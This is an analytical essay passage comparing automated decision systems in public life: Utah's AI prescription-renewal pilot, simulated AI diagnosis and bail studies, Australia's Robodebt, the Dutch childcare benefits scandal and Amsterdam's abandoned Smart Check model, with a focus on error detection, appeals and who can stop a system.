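In January 2026 Utah began letting an AI system made by Doctronic handle requests to renew prescriptions. State and federal law don't allow this, but Utah waived its requirements and the US Food and Drug Administration signalled that it would not step in, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). The system covers about 190 common drugs. It can't start a new prescription, change a treatment or renew a controlled substance.

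Utah planned to delegate prescription renewals to AI in three phases. In the first, a doctor would have to authorise every renewal. In the second, the company would check 10% of cases, and in the third, a random sample. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the pilot was still in its first phase about seven months after launch. Doctors were therefore still deciding whether to approve each renewal the AI recommended.

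The state published results for the first five months. Out of every 1,000 requests, the AI recommended renewing about 720 and referred about 280 to a doctor. The reviewing doctor agreed with 655 of the 720 recommendations and wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, about the other 65. A second doctor looked at those 65 and usually agreed with the AI, which left about 22 renewals that neither doctor supported. Doctors also thought that about 87 of the 280 referrals were overcautious.

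These percentages are weaker evidence than they seem. A second doctor looked only at cases where the first had objected, so the extra check could raise the AI's score but never lower it. The doctors relied on information the AI had gathered, and they worked for Doctronic. The sample was also small. The state has begun an independent review, which should provide better evidence.

If the pattern stayed the same in the next phase and the company checked one case in ten, it would review about two of the 22 doubtful renewals, and the other 20 would go ahead. That could be acceptable if the doubts are minor. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, written about three months into the pilot, says that nobody had reported a serious safety incident and that the disagreements between doctors and the AI carried at most "minor-to-moderate" risk.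 It adds that the office did not yet have robust evidence of any benefit.

The safeguards are mostly institutional. Utah's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) requires Doctronic to tell patients that they are dealing with AI and how to complain to the state. Doctronic must also send monthly reports with random examples of the system's work. Patients who are harmed can still sue, and either side can end the arrangement at any time.

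In one clause, the state promises not to discipline doctors merely for being named as the prescriber on a renewal when they haven't dealt with the patient. That is fairer than blaming someone who had no control, but a patient may learn nothing from the name on the prescription about who judged her case. Michelle Mello, a health law scholar at Stanford, finds the contract unclear about Doctronic's own accountability if the AI's mistakes injure someone, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*.

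The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) learned of the pilot only after it had started, and in April urged the state to suspend it immediately. The board wrote that every prescription renewal calls for a fresh look at doses, side effects and interactions with other drugs. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that a doctor was reviewing every renewal. The two sides have since set up a joint working group.

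That reply becomes weaker with each phase. Mello also warns of "scope creep", in which a company changes an accepted system without the scrutiny it faced at the start. Utah's AI office has said that overcaution is welcome in a new system, while Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz has said the company can tune the system to approve more. By October, *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) was describing three more pilots in the state. Utah's plan to delegate in stages is sensible, but so far it has produced very little evidence about what happens when no doctor is checking.

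### Simulated patients and simulated bail

Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (October 2026) reports a much larger advantage for AI, but its cases were simulated. The company's system, MAI-DxO, and a group of generalist physicians worked through the same cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the AI was right 83% of the time, compared with 36% for the physicians, who could use reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%.

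Those gaps are wide enough to justify a clinical trial, but they can't replace one. Real patients forget what they have taken, describe their symptoms badly and go home before the results come back. Real doctors would also have to decide what to do with the AI's answer.

The 2018 bail simulation by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues also left out the judge's decision, so the model's ranking alone determined who was jailed. In real courts a judge can usually overrule the score, so the predicted gains may not appear. In 2011, Kentucky began requiring judges to consider risk scores. Megan Stevenson, who also studied Virginia's scores, found only a small rise in releases in Kentucky, which faded as judges returned to their old habits.

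### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme used a calculation that anyone could follow, not AI in the sense of a model that learns. From 2015 the government compared the fortnightly earnings reported by people on benefits with their yearly income in tax records. Where the two didn't match, it asked the person to explain. If they didn't reply or couldn't find their old payslips, it divided their yearly income by 26 and treated the result as their earnings in every fortnight.

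Suppose a woman earned $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, lost her job, and claimed benefits for the other half. The calculation spread her yearly income of $26,000 evenly over 26 fortnights, so it counted $1,000 of income in each, including the 13 in which she had truthfully reported none. She then received a demand to repay benefits she had been entitled to.

Officials had used tax records to look for overpayments before, but they had normally asked employers for the details. Under Robodebt, the person accused had to get those details. In 2021, the Federal Court judge Bernard Murphy said the government had unlawfully claimed debts from about 433,000 people and collected some $751 million from about 381,000 of them. The government had to refund the money, and in 2025 it agreed to pay a further $475 million in compensation.

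In 2023 the official inquiry, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". Lawyers in the social services department had advised in 2014, before it began, that averaging income in this way did not fit the law. In 2017 a tribunal member, Terry Carney, repeatedly ruled that an average could not prove a debt. The department accepted those rulings without appealing, but kept using averages for everyone else. Because the tribunal didn't publish such rulings, other people with the same kind of debt couldn't learn about them. The scheme ended only after Deanna Amato, who had received one of the demands, took the government to the Federal Court, where it conceded in November 2019.

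Robodebt is evidence against the idea that an understandable system is a safe one. It was simpler than any model Cynthia Rudin would recommend. Its simplicity helped journalists and welfare lawyers work out what was wrong with the averaging within months of the first large wave of letters, but they had no power to stop it. A performance test that compared a few hundred averages with the matching payslips would have exposed the errors just as quickly.

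### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Human review did not prevent the harm at the Dutch tax authority. From 2013 the tax authority used a self-learning model to score applications for childcare benefit, and officials examined the highest-scoring ones by hand. In 2020 the Dutch Data Protection Authority found that the model used whether an applicant had Dutch nationality as an indicator, and judged this discriminatory. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the officials were not told why an application had scored highly, so they had nothing to check the suspicion against.

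The model was only part of the scandal. Officials also investigated all the customers of certain childminding agencies as suspected fraudsters, and demanded large repayments for small mistakes. Parents had to pay part of the cost of childcare, and if they couldn't prove they had paid their full share, the authority could demand back the entire year's benefit. This left some families owing tens of thousands of euros.

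A parliamentary committee described all this in *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice") in December 2020. It criticised ministers and officials, as well as the parliament that had passed the law and the courts that had upheld the harshest interpretation of it. The government resigned the following month, and the state has since recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims.

As in Australia, people inside and outside the system had warned of the problem. In 2017 the National Ombudsman called for compensation for some 230 families, and a lawyer at the tax authority advised her superiors that the agency had acted wrongly. Many parents appealed, but the country's highest administrative court backed the all-or-nothing rule until October 2019, so even a careful judge could do little for them.

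The case is awkward for advocates of human decision-making, but it does not refute them. The officials did not have the reasons behind the scores, and both they and the courts believed the rule they worked under left no room for leniency. Advocates would rightly say that the officials' review was never meaningful.

### Amsterdam's fair model

Amsterdam wanted to use a model without causing another scandal. Its system, Smart Check, was meant to pick out welfare applications for staff to investigate. Lighthouse Reports, *MIT Technology Review* and the newspaper *Trouw* published a joint investigation of it in 2025, after the city gave the reporters unusual access to the model and its test results.

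The city did nearly everything that critics of such systems ask for. It chose an explainable boosting machine, which learns a separate effect for each factor and adds them up, so anyone can see how much each factor raised a person's score. Smart Check used 15 factors, such as a person's assets and earlier benefit claims, and left out nationality, gender and age. The city also hired outside reviewers, tested for bias and consulted a council of benefit recipients and their advocates, which opposed the project.

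Engineers trained the first version of the model on about 3,400 past investigations. It wrongly flagged people with a migrant background more often than others, even though it wasn't given their nationality. The engineers then changed the weight of different groups in the training data, and the gap nearly disappeared in tests.

The city then tried the model on real applications in 2023. This time it wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often. It also did no better than caseworkers at choosing whom to investigate. One likely reason is that the model was trained on data about people staff had already picked out as suspicious, who may differ from applicants in general. The city dropped Smart Check that November, after spending roughly €500,000.

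The model failed in a way that neither its readability nor bias tests on old data had revealed in advance. The process still worked, because the city ran a trial, looked at the results and stopped before the system reached everyone. Benefit recipients had advised against the system from the start. After the trial ended, applicants went back to being judged by caseworkers, whose own biases had produced the first model's training data.

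### Seeing errors, appealing and stopping

| Case | How soon could anyone see errors? | Could the person affected appeal? | Who could stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast screening | Within about two years, as missed cancers appeared | No formal appeal, but a woman with symptoms could see a doctor | The researchers and the health service |
| Waymo | At once, when a car crashed or entered a closed road | Only by complaining or suing afterwards | State regulators, and the company |
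| Utah | Within days, while doctors review every renewal | Yes, by complaining to the state or asking her own doctor | The state or the company, at any time |
| Robodebt | Within months, through tribunals and the press | Yes, but winning changed nothing for others | Ministers, who did so only when facing defeat in court |
| Dutch childcare benefit | By 2017 at the latest | Yes, but the courts upheld the rule until 2019 | Ministers and parliament, after years of warnings |
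| Amsterdam | During the pilot | Staff investigated before any refusal | The city government, which did |

A right to appeal does not distinguish the successes from the failures. People could formally appeal in both of the worst cases, Australia and the Netherlands, while passengers in a driverless car cannot appeal its decisions. In both countries, officials, tribunals and ombudsmen had also noticed the errors years before the schemes ended.

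The cases differed in who bore the loss from a mistake. Waymo loses money after a crash and may lose its permit, so it has good reason to find the cause. The governments, by contrast, took in money from wrong debts. Australia's had already counted Robodebt's expected savings in its budget, so admitting the fault would have created a shortfall. An institution that profits from its errors needs someone outside it with the power to stop the system, and in both countries outside intervention came late.

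Explanation was useful but secondary in these cases. Engineers will need to know why the cars misread roadworks, and it helped critics prove Robodebt wrong that its averaging was simple. Explaining a decision to the individual did not prevent large-scale harm in any of the six cases, though the Dutch parents were never given an explanation, so it is unknown whether one would have helped them.

### How far to trust these cases

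These six cases are not a representative sample. Robodebt and the childcare scandal are famous because they led to court cases and public inquiries, and a system that wrongly refuses a few hundred people a year may never lead to either. Amsterdam's failure is public only because the city opened its files. Other cities may have quietly dropped similar models or kept using them.

The favourable evidence is also biased. Waymo, Doctronic and Microsoft all produced or supplied the evidence about their own systems, and Waymo chose to publish its mileage. Judging driverless cars by Waymo alone would also leave out services that failed. Waymo's former rival Cruise lost its Californian permits in 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian along the road, and its owner, General Motors, later closed the service.

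Records of human error are often missing too. The Swedish trial had them because half the women received the usual service. Driving has police reports, which have known gaps. Utah has almost nothing to compare the AI with, because nobody seems to have counted how often ordinary prescription renewals go wrong. The pilot's doctors can therefore say whether they agree with the AI, but not whether it is safer than they are. Doctronic told the state in its proposal that clinicians often renew prescriptions without any contact with the patient, whereas the licensing board says that each renewal requires reassessment. If the company is right, the AI may already ask more questions than many doctors do.

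The successes and failures also involve different kinds of decision, and errors are easier to detect in some than in others. A later diagnosis can reveal a missed cancer, and a crash leaves a damaged car, but to know that a debt is wrong, someone has to find old payslips and read the statute. Breast screening may therefore have gone better than benefit schemes because of the task rather than the safeguards. Separating the two effects would take Swedish-style trials in welfare offices, and Amsterdam's short pilot is the closest to that among these cases.
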